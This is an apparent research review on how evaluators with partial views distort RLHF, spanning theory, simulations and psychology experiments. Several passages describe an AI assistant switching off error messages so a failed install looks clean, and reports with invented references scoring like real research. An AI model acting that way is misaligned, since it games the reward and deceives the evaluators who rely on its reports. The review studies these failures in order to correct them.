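Changing the rule the evaluator uses to choose would not always help. Lang and colleagues prove this with an example that fits the hospital well. A system can decline to write a report, invent one or do real research, which occasionally turns up too little, so that the system has to decline after all. Research is best, declining is second and inventing is worst. The evaluator can't tell invented reports from real ones, so the reward model has to give both the same score. If that score is higher than the score for declining, inventing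 earns the most reward because it always produces a report and research doesn't. If it is lower, always declining earns the most. Research therefore never comes out ahead, whatever rule the evaluator uses.

### When the developer knows what the evaluator believes

Part of the trouble is that the algorithm treats the evaluator as if she had seen everything. If the developer instead knows B exactly and builds it into the training, he can infer the differences between the expected values of logs from the evaluator's choices, then look for a return function that would produce those differences.

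Many reward functions may fit the same choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator sees that log and thinks the two cases equally likely. Both successes are actually worth 10 points to her, but if a success were worth 110 with the messages off and −90 with them on, the log would have the same expected value and she would make the same choices. A developer could therefore infer that she strongly prefers successes with the messages off, and train the assistant to switch them off.

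The ambiguity theorem (5.2) describes exactly what remains unknown, apart from a constant. Two conditions limit how an inferred return function can differ from the true one:

- The difference must average to zero over what she believes, for every log. Mathematicians call the set of such differences the kernel of B, or ker B.
- The difference must be one that rewards for individual states can add up to. This set is the image of Γ, or im Γ, where Γ is the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for histories.

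The *ambiguity* is the set of differences that meet both conditions, ker B ∩ im Γ. If this set contains only zero, her comparisons determine the return function. Otherwise, no amount of comparison data will determine it.

The second condition can resolve ambiguity about values even when the evaluator can't tell two histories apart. In another example, the assistant installs Python and then may install NumPy, a package for Python. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, so it produces the same log as stopping after Python. The evaluator's choices among the other logs determine the value of stopping, because each state in a history with stopping also occurs in histories she can identify. Once the developer knows that value and how likely the evaluator thinks each explanation is, the developer can calculate the value of a silent success from the value of the ambiguous log.

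Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation. They fitted reward models to a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities, once with standard RLHF and once with a method that accounted for her belief, and then computed the best policy for each model. In the NumPy example, the assistant could also install with a long, detailed log, which showed that the installation had succeeded but reduced the reward by one point because she didn't want to read it. "Trust" in the table is the probability she assigns to a silent success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The true averages, in brackets, follow from the rewards in the examples.

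| Setting | Standard RLHF | With her belief built in | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors (3.0) | Hide errors (3.0) | Install openly (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% chance, 90% suspicion | Install openly (−2.5) | Stop (1.0) | Stop (1.0) |
| NumPy, 50% chance, 90% trust | Stop (1.0) | Install silently (3.0) | Install silently (3.0) |
| NumPy, 50% chance, 10% trust | Install with long log (2.5) | Install silently (3.0) | Install silently (3.0) |

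Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings, and accounting for her belief corrected three of them. It made no difference in the first setting, because it is ambiguous how much a success with the error messages off is worth. The second setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. They also describe a case in which some of the return functions compatible with her choices lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs does, so a developer who corrects for her belief could end up with a worse policy.

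These simulations show that the mathematics works in examples with a handful of states, a simulated evaluator and a belief that the developer knows exactly. Nobody knows a real evaluator's belief exactly, so Lang and colleagues prove a robustness result (Theorem 5.4) for cases with no ambiguity. If the developer's version of the belief is off by a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most ρ times the size of the true return function, times a factor that depends on B. That factor grows quickly when two different return functions would lead to almost the same choices, so the guarantee is weakest where the comparisons carry the least information.

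### Modelling beliefs about properties

People think about whether the code is secure or the references are real, rather than assigning probabilities to every possible history of a complicated system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, rebuild the model on beliefs of this kind. Each output has a true strength for each property, and the evaluator has a belief about each strength. She values an output by multiplying each believed strength by a weight and adding the results. A developer who knows both the true and believed strengths can work out her weights from her feedback, then apply them to the true strengths.

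In one example, an evaluator judges blocks of code on four properties, including whether the code has a security vulnerability. She looks at four blocks and doesn't notice that one is vulnerable. Because she thinks none of them is, her feedback would be the same whatever weight she gives to vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore fit her feedback perfectly with a return function that rewards vulnerabilities.

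Adding one block with a vulnerability she notices solves the problem, even though she still misses the other vulnerability. Suppose she gives 1 point for valid code and takes off 4 for any vulnerability she sees. She gives the new block −3 and the block with the missed vulnerability 1. A reward model trained on these scores using only the blocks' true properties would have different scores for two identical blocks, and might predict −1 for both. A developer who knows that she missed the other vulnerability can infer that validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −4, and correct that block's score to −3.

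Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is guaranteed to be complete when scaling and adding the evaluator's believed lists can reproduce the true list for every output. She can therefore be wrong about many outputs, as long as her beliefs vary enough across the set to separate the weights. For the hospital, this suggests including some reports whose invented references she is certain to notice, perhaps because a librarian has marked them. Her reaction to them would show how much she cares about sourcing.

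The developer still has to know whether an ordinary report's references are real to score it, and what she believed about them to interpret her feedback. Lang and Forré relax the second requirement by letting the developer use a substitute for her true belief model. The substitute must *cover* the true model, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If it is also complete, they prove that the developer will infer the correct return function (Theorem 3.2). Covering makes completeness harder to achieve, because a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. The substitute has to include whatever she cares about while staying narrow enough for her feedback to determine the weights.

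They propose building such a substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model. They are hopeful because of research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they present no experiments.

### What selection does to a hidden property

If the evaluator makes the same guess about a hidden property for every output, the reward model's scores won't reflect that property. How the property changes then depends on how it relates to the visible properties and how strongly the developer selects for them.

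The mildest form of selection is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the best score. If the visible score follows a bell curve, the best of 16 outputs scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average. A hidden property with correlation ρ to the score changes, on average, by 1.77 × ρ of its own standard deviations. As in the formula for agreement, the hidden property is ρ times the visible score plus an independent part, and selection changes only the first part on average.

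| Correlation with the visible score | Average change in the hidden property |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.88 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.88 |

If accuracy and clarity tend to go together, keeping the clearest of 16 reports also improves accuracy, even though nobody checks it. If they are unrelated, accuracy stays the same. If they are negatively correlated, accuracy falls, but the sum of the two can still rise. When both have the same spread and count equally, the sum changes by 1.77 × (1 + ρ) standard deviations, where ρ is their correlation, so it never falls. But if accuracy has twice the spread of clarity and the correlation is −0.8, the sum changes by 1.77 × (1 − 1.6), or about −1.06 standard deviations of clarity, and the developer would do better to pick a report at random.

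Best-of-16 selection only chooses among outputs the system already produces. Training changes those outputs, so the correlation among current reports may not hold afterward. A system rewarded for writing clearly might first drop its clumsy sentences, which does no harm, and later drop the caveats that made its claims true.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens if optimisation continues without limit in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value (Theorem 1). This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can improve its score by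 lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to no more than 100. No attribute can fall below zero. The designer's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when every attribute is at 5. The total then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, which leaves the designer worse off than at the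 start.

The final loss is modest here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can exceed any limit when, roughly, pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough (Theorem 2). Diminishing returns help create such cases. Each extra point of revenue is worth less than the one before, while each further loss of well-being does at least as much harm as the last.

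Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks can draw effort away from the others. A flat wage may then be better than a bonus. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the parallel with AI and argues that gaps in a reward function are a fundamental problem, not just a result of poor engineering.

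Both results depend on the properties competing for something, such as effort, space or attention. Accuracy and clarity compete for space on the page, but a system may be able to improve both for a long time before it has to trade one for the other. The proofs also assume that the system keeps optimising until it can gain nothing more. Finding out whether real training gets that far requires experiments with trained language models.

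Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing attributes that the objective omits, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. Regular revision works in their model if the system changes the world slowly enough between revisions and lowers an omitted attribute only to gain on one that counts. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome. But the person who revises the objective has to know how much each attribute matters in the current state, including those the system hasn't been scored on. In the hospital's case, someone must carry out a full inspection from time to time.

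### Hidden from the evaluator or hidden from the learner

The learning algorithm can also lack information about the evaluator. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who made a comparison or which instructions they followed.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20 per cent it is worth +20. On average it is worth +3.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons ranks answers by Borda score, their average chance of winning, so it learns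 to leave the grant out. Each user has a full view of what the answer is worth to her, but the reward model doesn't receive her income.

The loss occurs because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much she prefers it. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, however many comparisons it has. The fitted ranking matches the average values if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. In the Pell Grant example, the variation differs between answers, because income matters a great deal for answers that mention the grant and very little for the rest.

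To detect hidden context, the paper trains reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range means that people's choices about that response conflict in a way the text can't explain. The test used a dataset in which evaluators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained on only the helpfulness half, and 77 per cent when it trained on only the harmlessness half. When it trained on both, that fell to 53 per cent.

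Using the ranges can also make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers, a standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25 per cent of the time. A version that judged each response by the bottom end of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

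This method finds hidden context by looking for conflict between choices, so it cannot find a property that every evaluator misses. If nobody opens the references, people will agree about reports with invented references as often as they agree about other reports, and the reward model will give those reports a narrow range of scores. Recording who made each comparison, and why, would help with the Pell Grant but not with the invented references, which someone has to check directly.

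The two problems occur together when an evaluator checks one property at random and nobody records which. If the developer records it, the reward model can learn a separate score for each property and add the scores with the right weights, provided that the evaluator correctly judges each property she checks.

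## Psychological experiments on comparing options with missing information

The calculations so far mostly assumed that an evaluator replaces a missing fact with her best guess and gives the guess the same weight as a known fact. Psychologists have been testing whether people do this since the 1970s. In their experiments, participants chose between students, health clubs or laptops after seeing two or three facts about each option, and the experimenters decided which facts to leave out.

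### Two students with one score in common

In *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) asked people to compare pairs of high-school students and predict the difference in their college grades. Both students in a pair had a score on the same dimension, such as English skills. Each also had a score that the other lacked. For example, student A might have a score for quantitative aptitude and student B a score for the need to achieve success.

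Regression can recover how much each score counted, by finding the weights that best predict a person's estimates:

estimated gap (A − B) = u × (A's English − B's English) + v × (A's aptitude) − w × (B's need to achieve) + a constant.

In five experiments where people compared two students, they gave a dimension more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did. This can change which student they choose. Suppose the three dimensions are English, aptitude and need to achieve, which are unrelated and matter equally, and the average on each is 50. Student A has 50 for English and 65 for aptitude, and student B has 60 for English and 52 for need to achieve. Filling each gap with 50 gives A a total of 165 and B 162. But someone who gives English a third more weight than the other scores will pick B.

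This extra weight is hard to defend. A high English score suggests high marks elsewhere, so it should count for slightly more when another score is missing, but so should the aptitude score. If all three dimensions are equally correlated, both known scores should get the same extra weight. A better justification is that people may not know the scales, since someone with no idea whether 65 is a good aptitude score can still see that 60 in English beats 50. But according to Kivetz and Simonson, people were also given detailed information about how the scores were spread, and they still overweighted the shared one.

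Slovic and MacPhillamy also tried cautioning people against giving the shared dimension more weight, and giving them the correct answers with rewards for accuracy, but neither reduced the effect. Their explanation is that comparing two students on one dimension takes less mental effort than comparing them across dimensions.

Körner, Gertzen and colleagues (2007), in *Comparative judgments with missing information*, later asked people which of two applicants was better qualified for a scholarship when some school grades were missing. People again gave more weight to subjects with grades for both applicants, but only if the subjects were of medium importance. This may be because people look at a very important grade even without another to compare it with, and ignore a trivial one either way.

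### Cycles among health clubs and laptops

Kivetz and Simonson worked out that this habit could make choices contradict each other. They recruited about 3,000 people at an airport and a science museum and showed them pairs of options from sets like this one:

| Health club | Yearly fee | Exercise machines | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $230 | Average | – |
| B | $420 | – | 6 minutes |
| C | – | Very good | 18 minutes |

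If people choose between each pair by the one shared fact, they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, as with the three partly marked reports. Participants also saw the typical range for each attribute, such as 5 to 30 minutes for the drive.

In one set of studies, each person chose from all three pairs in a category, with unrelated questions in between. Some of them went round the whole cycle:

| Product | People | Predicted cycle | Reverse cycle |
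|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 94 | 28% | 1% |
| Yogurts | 142 | 14% | 0% |
| Cordless phones | 131 | 12% | under 1% |

People choosing at random would produce both cycles equally often, so guessing can't explain the difference. Most people still chose consistently. Kivetz and Simonson think their counts of cycles are too low, because people may remember earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. Participants were in fact least likely to follow the shared attribute on the last of their three pairs.

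To avoid this problem, Kivetz and Simonson also gave each pair to a different group. With the laptops, 62 per cent chose A over B, 64 per cent chose B over C and 79 per cent chose C over A. Kivetz and Simonson multiplied these shares to estimate that 31 per cent of people would have completed the cycle. The estimates for four other categories were between 27 and 30 per cent.

The multiplication is unreliable because a group can show this pattern even when nobody in it has cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox. Each majority in that paradox is two-thirds, so multiplying the shares would give 30 per cent instead of zero. Regenwetter and colleagues set out a limit for such groups: if everyone's ranking is consistent, the three shares can add up to at most 200 per cent. In the five categories they add up to between 194 and 205 per cent, close enough to the limit for chance to account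 for the excess. The counts from people who saw all three pairs are therefore better evidence, though they could include people whose tastes shifted between questions.

Two further experiments help to show that the missing information was responsible for the original choices. In the first, Kivetz and Simonson filled in the missing laptop facts with values near the middle of each range. Anyone who had been guessing average values should have chosen as before. Instead, the majority preferences reversed and still formed a cycle: 64 per cent now preferred B to A, 70 per cent C to B and 62 per cent A to C. The laptop most people chose in each pair was now better on two of the three attributes, so people may have been counting the attributes on which each laptop was better.

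A careful person might form a cycle because she learns something different about the market from each pair. Kivetz and Simonson tested this explanation in their second experiment. They showed everyone all three laptops or yogurts, then said that one was out of stock and asked them to choose between the other two. Everyone in a category now had the same information, but about two-thirds of each group still chose the option that was better on the shared attribute.

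### Reasons for a choice, and effects on the next one

Kivetz and Simonson asked 115 people to explain their choices in writing before marking them. They cited an attribute as a reason in 59 per cent of cases when both options had a value for it, and in 40 per cent when only one did.

People also treated the same missing value differently depending on which option it belonged to. They held it against an option 20 per cent of the time when that option lost on the shared attribute, and 10 per cent of the time when it won. They explicitly dismissed the missing value in 1 per cent of cases when the option lost and 12 per cent when it won. One person wrote that "usually driving time is not a problem for me". A study in which 64 people thought aloud showed the same pattern, with smaller relative differences.

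Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people form a tentative preference from the attribute the options share, then interpret the missing information in favour of that preference. They acknowledge that participants may instead have come up with their reasons after deciding. Stated reasons are weak evidence of which came first, since people sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

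The biased choices also felt easier. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, people rated their choices 3.4 on average when they picked the option that was better on the shared attribute and 4.1 when they picked the one that was worse. Finding a comparison easy is therefore a poor sign that an evaluator got it right.

Asking people to rate the importance of each attribute before choosing had mixed results. It lowered the share who preferred laptop B to C from 64 to 43 per cent, which broke the cycle in the group's choices. With yogurts, it weakened one preference in the cycle but another grew stronger, so the estimated rate of cycles hardly changed. People who said they enjoy hard thinking chose more consistently. With cordless phones, most of them preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. They chose the phone that was better on the shared attribute in two pairs and the one that was worse on it in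 the third, because any consistent ranking of these three phones must go against the shared attribute at least once.

Choosing between options with missing information also affected later choices where nothing was missing. In another study, 348 people made two choices in which the same attribute was given for both options each time, then a third between two fully described options. In the third choice between yogurts, both had equal fat, but one tasted better and the other had far more vitamins. The share choosing the tastier one differed by 26 percentage points between people who had just compared yogurts on taste and people who had compared them on vitamins. For laptops, the difference was 15 points. When people did ten minutes of other tasks before the third choice, the differences were 23 points for yogurts and 12 for laptops, though the laptop difference could be due to chance.

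This complicates using full inspection as a standard. An evaluator who compares reports on clarity alone and then inspects two of them completely may give clarity more weight than she would have without the earlier comparisons. Someone who hasn't made those comparisons would be a safer choice for the full inspection.

### Discounting, inferring or overlooking

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what people do when an option is missing a value. Meyer suggested in 1981 that people treat the option as less attractive because something is unknown. Others, including Johnson and Levin in 1985, proposed that people infer the missing value. A third possibility is that people don't notice anything is missing, which researchers call *omission neglect*.

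Suppose a camera has two known marks of 9 and a missing third mark, for which the average is 5. Someone who fills the gap with the average will give the camera 23 points in total. Someone who discounts for the missing mark might assume a 3 and get 21. Someone who infers it from the other two might guess 7 and get 25. Someone who overlooks the gap will be as impressed as if all three marks were 9, for a total of 27.

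Discounting and inference overlap, because suspecting the worst about a missing value is also an inference. What people infer depends on why they think the value is missing. In experiments by Johnson and Levin and by Huber and McCann, among others, people assumed a bad value when the omission looked deliberate, as it might in an advertisement. In other experiments, such as those by Ford and Smith, people inferred the missing value from something they could see, for example by taking a high price as a sign of high quality.

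Researchers agree less on how often people infer missing values without a prompt. In Kivetz and Simonson's studies, people mentioned an inference for only about 12 per cent of missing values, but they may have made others without mentioning them. Körner and colleagues tracked which grades people looked at and for how long. People looked longer at one applicant's grade when the other applicant's grade in that subject was missing, which the researchers take as a sign of inference. It could also mean that a single grade is harder to interpret than two side by side.

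The evidence for omission neglect comes mainly from studies in which people judge one thing at a time. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave each of 171 students one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other covered components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the experimenters took the comments away and asked which attributes matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 attributes from the set they had read and 1.23 from the other.

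Because different students read different sets, the gap can't come from one set being more important. It may partly reflect memory, since people tend to list what they have just read. Students who knew little about bicycles named, on average, 2.31 attributes from the set they had read and 1.00 from the other. The most knowledgeable students named 2.22 and 1.78, a difference small enough to be chance, but there were only 18 students in that group.

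In an earlier experiment by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr, people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera just as highly and confidently after reading a few good things about it as after reading many. They gave more moderate ratings only when the experimenters made them aware that important information was missing.

Telling people that a fact is missing can therefore reduce overconfidence in those who hadn't noticed, but it does not stop them from relying on the attribute the options share or tell them how much to allow for the missing fact. Kivetz and Simonson's participants relied on the shared attribute even though the usual layout printed "Information Unavailable" where the value should have been. They did so to much the same extent when a sentence about each laptop left the missing fact out.

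This also bears on Tversky's suggestion that people would value each option as a whole if they saw the options separately. The sentences made it harder to compare laptops one attribute at a time, but the cycles were about as common. Kivetz and Simonson also had people rate each option instead of choosing, with both options still on the same page. They tentatively found that the cycles remained but may have been weaker.

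### One at a time or side by side

A fact that people can see may still have little effect on their judgment if they can't tell whether it is good or bad. Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw only one dictionary and others saw both, and all said how much they would pay.

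| Dictionary | Average offer, seen alone | Average offer, seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee attributed the reversal to what he called *evaluability*, or how easily someone can judge a value without anything to compare it with. People can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affected their offers until they saw another dictionary with twice as many. Everyone answered in dollars, so a change in the question can't explain the reversal.

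Judging options side by side seems right for a dictionary, because people buy one for its entries. But it can mislead when it makes a small difference stand out, because the buyer will take home only one option and the difference may not matter to her afterwards.

Seeing two options together also makes some omissions easier to notice. In another experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, some students read three good things about a car, and others read the same description alongside one that listed six different good things about a second car. The second group gave less weight to the three facts about the first car and judged it less extremely. Thinking about the criteria before reading the description also helped.

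Pairwise comparison can help people notice something one option left out, because the other option mentions it. But it also makes them more likely to rely too heavily on an attribute that both options mention, and it doesn't help them notice an attribute that neither mentions.

*Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) models a decision as a series of small comparisons, with attention determining which comes next. The model explains some effects of layout by the comparisons people make. Most earlier models of this kind allowed people to compare options only within an attribute, such as one laptop's processor speed with another's. This one also allows comparisons across attributes, such as one laptop's speed with another's memory.

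They tested the model on the *attraction effect*, in which adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not clearly worse than its rival, makes people more likely to choose the first option. The model predicts that the effect will weaken as the share of comparisons made across attributes rises, and disappear when that share reaches half. In two online experiments with a total of 954 adults, the effect was strong when the attributes had different units, such as gigahertz and gigabytes. It mostly disappeared when both attributes were ratings on the same scale, which makes comparing across attributes easier.

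Slovic and MacPhillamy got a different result when scores were missing. Giving the dimensions equal averages and spreads did not remove the extra weight people put on the shared one. The experiments by Hayes and colleagues had no missing values, so they can't show why a common scale would remove one bias and not the other. Perhaps a missing score stops people from looking for comparisons across dimensions, even when the available scores would allow them.

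### From short tables to long texts

Most of these experiments described the options with a few numbers or labels in a table, which may exaggerate some of the effects. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) argues this about the attraction effect, which appears when every attribute of a product is given as a number, such as a durability rating of 7.2 for a toaster oven. The effect typically doesn't appear when people taste a drink or see the quality of a hotel room in a photograph. The proposed reason is that impressions like these don't support the precise comparisons that drive the effect. Clarity of prose is more like the taste of a drink than a durability rating, so evaluators may not compare the clarity of two reports the way shoppers compare prices.

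Teachers already compare whole texts in pairs, using a method called comparative judgement. Several judges each choose the better piece in many pairs of student work, and their choices give a ranking. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut applied the method to young learners' writing in English and noted that research in several educational settings supports its reliability. So people can judge longer material consistently. But a judge can read all of a child's essay, and reliability doesn't show that the judgments are right.

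The weight people give a property depends partly on whether they can compare it, and this seems likely to hold for AI outputs too. Slovic and MacPhillamy found this with scores, Kivetz and Simonson with products, and Hsee with values that people could see but not interpret. The hospital's evaluator can compare the clarity of two reports at a glance. If she checks some references in report A and none in report B, she can't compare the reports on their references, and these studies suggest that she will give what she found in A too little weight. Checking three references in each would probably influence her more than checking six in one. We can't estimate how much more from these experiments, because the participants were mostly choosing imaginary products with nothing at stake.

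The largest difference is that Kivetz and Simonson told participants which attributes mattered and gave the range for each, while a forty-page report comes with no such list. The students who read about the bicycle are a closer parallel, because nobody told them that the description left out the warranty. If neither report on the blood thinner discusses patients with poor kidneys, comparing the reports won't reveal the omission. To notice it, the evaluator has to know already that kidney function affects the dose.

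## People judging long AI outputs: experiments and workplace data

The most direct way to test how a partial view affects people's choices would be to show them some properties of two AI outputs, record which output they choose, then reveal the other properties and ask them to choose again. No published experiment seems to do exactly this, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The closest design is in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), where people get advice from an AI assistant without knowing that it has a hidden incentive. They rate the advice for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and say whether they plan to act on it. The researchers then disclose the incentive and ask the same five questions again. This measures whether people change their opinion of one piece of advice, not whether they change their choice between two. The disclosure is also about the assistant's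 aim, so someone who then lowers her accuracy rating has a new reason to be suspicious but knows no more than before about whether the advice is true.

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) asked people to choose between two answers, but first told them which statements were false. In one experiment, 74 people chose between a plain ChatGPT answer and the same answer with its true statements in bold and its false ones crossed out. They preferred the plain version 60 per cent of the time. Another 75 people made the same choice knowing that they would then have to say whether a statement in the answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They preferred the plain version 51 per cent of the time.

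In two further experiments, people chose between a confident answer that they knew was false and an admission that ChatGPT might not know. They picked the false answer 70 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent when they had to check a statement afterwards. (One table in the paper swaps the labels for the first of these results, but the text and abstract agree that the false answer won.)

So revealing an error may not change someone's choice. When asked, the same participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they liked the plain version because it looked neater. Participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the answers, so unlike a doctor choosing a dose, they had little reason to care whether the answers were true.

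A direct test would also need a second group that sees every property from the start, because people who have already chosen from a partial view may stick to their choice. Kivetz and Simonson found that comparing options on one attribute affects later choices made with complete information.

### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, participants were shown one reply as the one they had selected and were asked to explain why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, it was the reply they had rejected. The other reply was no longer on the screen, so they had to rely on memory.

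Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, which leaves 91 per cent undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu then traced each written reason to its source:

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the reply she had chosen | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the reply she had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the reply she had rejected | 21% |
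| Reasons too vague to trace | 35.5% |

In the second row, for example, one person praised the details about "what Columbus wanted to do", which appeared only in the reply she had originally chosen. She seems to have remembered her reason without noticing that it no longer matched the text in front of her. Language models made these classifications, and Wu checked them by hand.

Some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Two-fifths of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected to a swap described the swaps in a final questionnaire. Wu puts the true rate of undetected swaps between 86 and 94 per cent, but that calculation assumes the 200 swaps were independent. The uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed four swaps.

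The study gives good reason to distrust the reasons people write after they choose. In about one swap in five, people defended the reply they hadn't chosen as if they had chosen it, citing details from it. A hospital that wants to know why its evaluator preferred report B should have her record, as she reads, which references she opens and which errors she finds.

The study provides much less evidence about the choices themselves. Wu changed what people saw after they had chosen, so the original choices were still on record, and a developer who stores only choices would have had the same data. Nobody chose twice, so the study doesn't measure internal consistency, and 91 per cent is not an error rate for human comparisons. Wu lists repeat testing as future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, but that is disagreement between people, and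 many of the pairs may have been close.

The replies were also short, between 50 and 500 characters. Someone who has spent twenty minutes on two long reports might find it easier to recognise the one she chose, or might remember less of it.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, telling each that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. The models could still see their first answers, however. When Wu had one model, DeepSeek-R1, give its first answer without reasons, the share of false reports it accepted rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent. Most models also switched when Wu reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, and the typical model did so 91 per cent of the time.

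### Flipped labels

In separate experiments, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in some of them, chosen at random. Wu decided in advance what shares to swap, and these are unrelated to the 91 per cent in the human study.

With 10 per cent of the training labels swapped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at predicting choices it hadn't trained on. It lost 4.5 points with 30 per cent swapped and 17.4 points with half swapped, which reduced its accuracy to chance. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected outputs shrank much faster. It halved with about 16 per cent of labels swapped for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger one.

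The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain the difference. Suppose people prefer x to y with probability P, and someone then swaps a share s of the labels. The recorded share in favour of x becomes

s + (1 − 2s) × P.

If P is 80 per cent and s is 30 per cent, x wins 62 per cent of the recorded comparisons. The fitted gap between x and y shrinks by nearly two-thirds, but x still ranks higher, and accuracy depends only on which output ranks higher. With unlimited data, random swaps would leave every ranking unchanged as long as they affected fewer than half the labels. A small gap is harder to distinguish from noise, however, when data are limited. The model trained with 30 per cent of labels swapped ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

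Errors affect a model more when they fall on close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the resulting model's choices differed from the original's on 40 per cent of test pairs. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent with the largest gaps, they differed on 23 per cent.

Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to a prompt, and used the model trained on the original labels to judge the picks. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random. The scores it gave its own picks still rose with more replies to choose from, but this isn't evidence that selection is working, because with any scorer the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four.

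If every evaluator missed the same property, accuracy wouldn't fall, because the test comparisons would contain the same mistakes as the training ones.

### What people give weight to

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of online workers to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

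The raters may have cared little about factual errors or may not have noticed them. A second experiment gives some evidence that people fail to notice. Hosking and Blunsom's team used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, asked online workers to mark the errors, then checked a sample themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. They marked more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious text. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

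The researchers' check is only an estimate of the truth, and they acknowledge that it isn't strictly unbiased. Assertive outputs also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but this could be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

People's overall impression of an output also affects how they judge its individual properties. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a reply that belonged to a different request. The mismatch made the reply irrelevant but didn't affect whether its facts were true, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. Workers still marked it as having more factual errors. Separate marks for accuracy and clarity from the hospital's evaluator may therefore both reflect the same overall impression.

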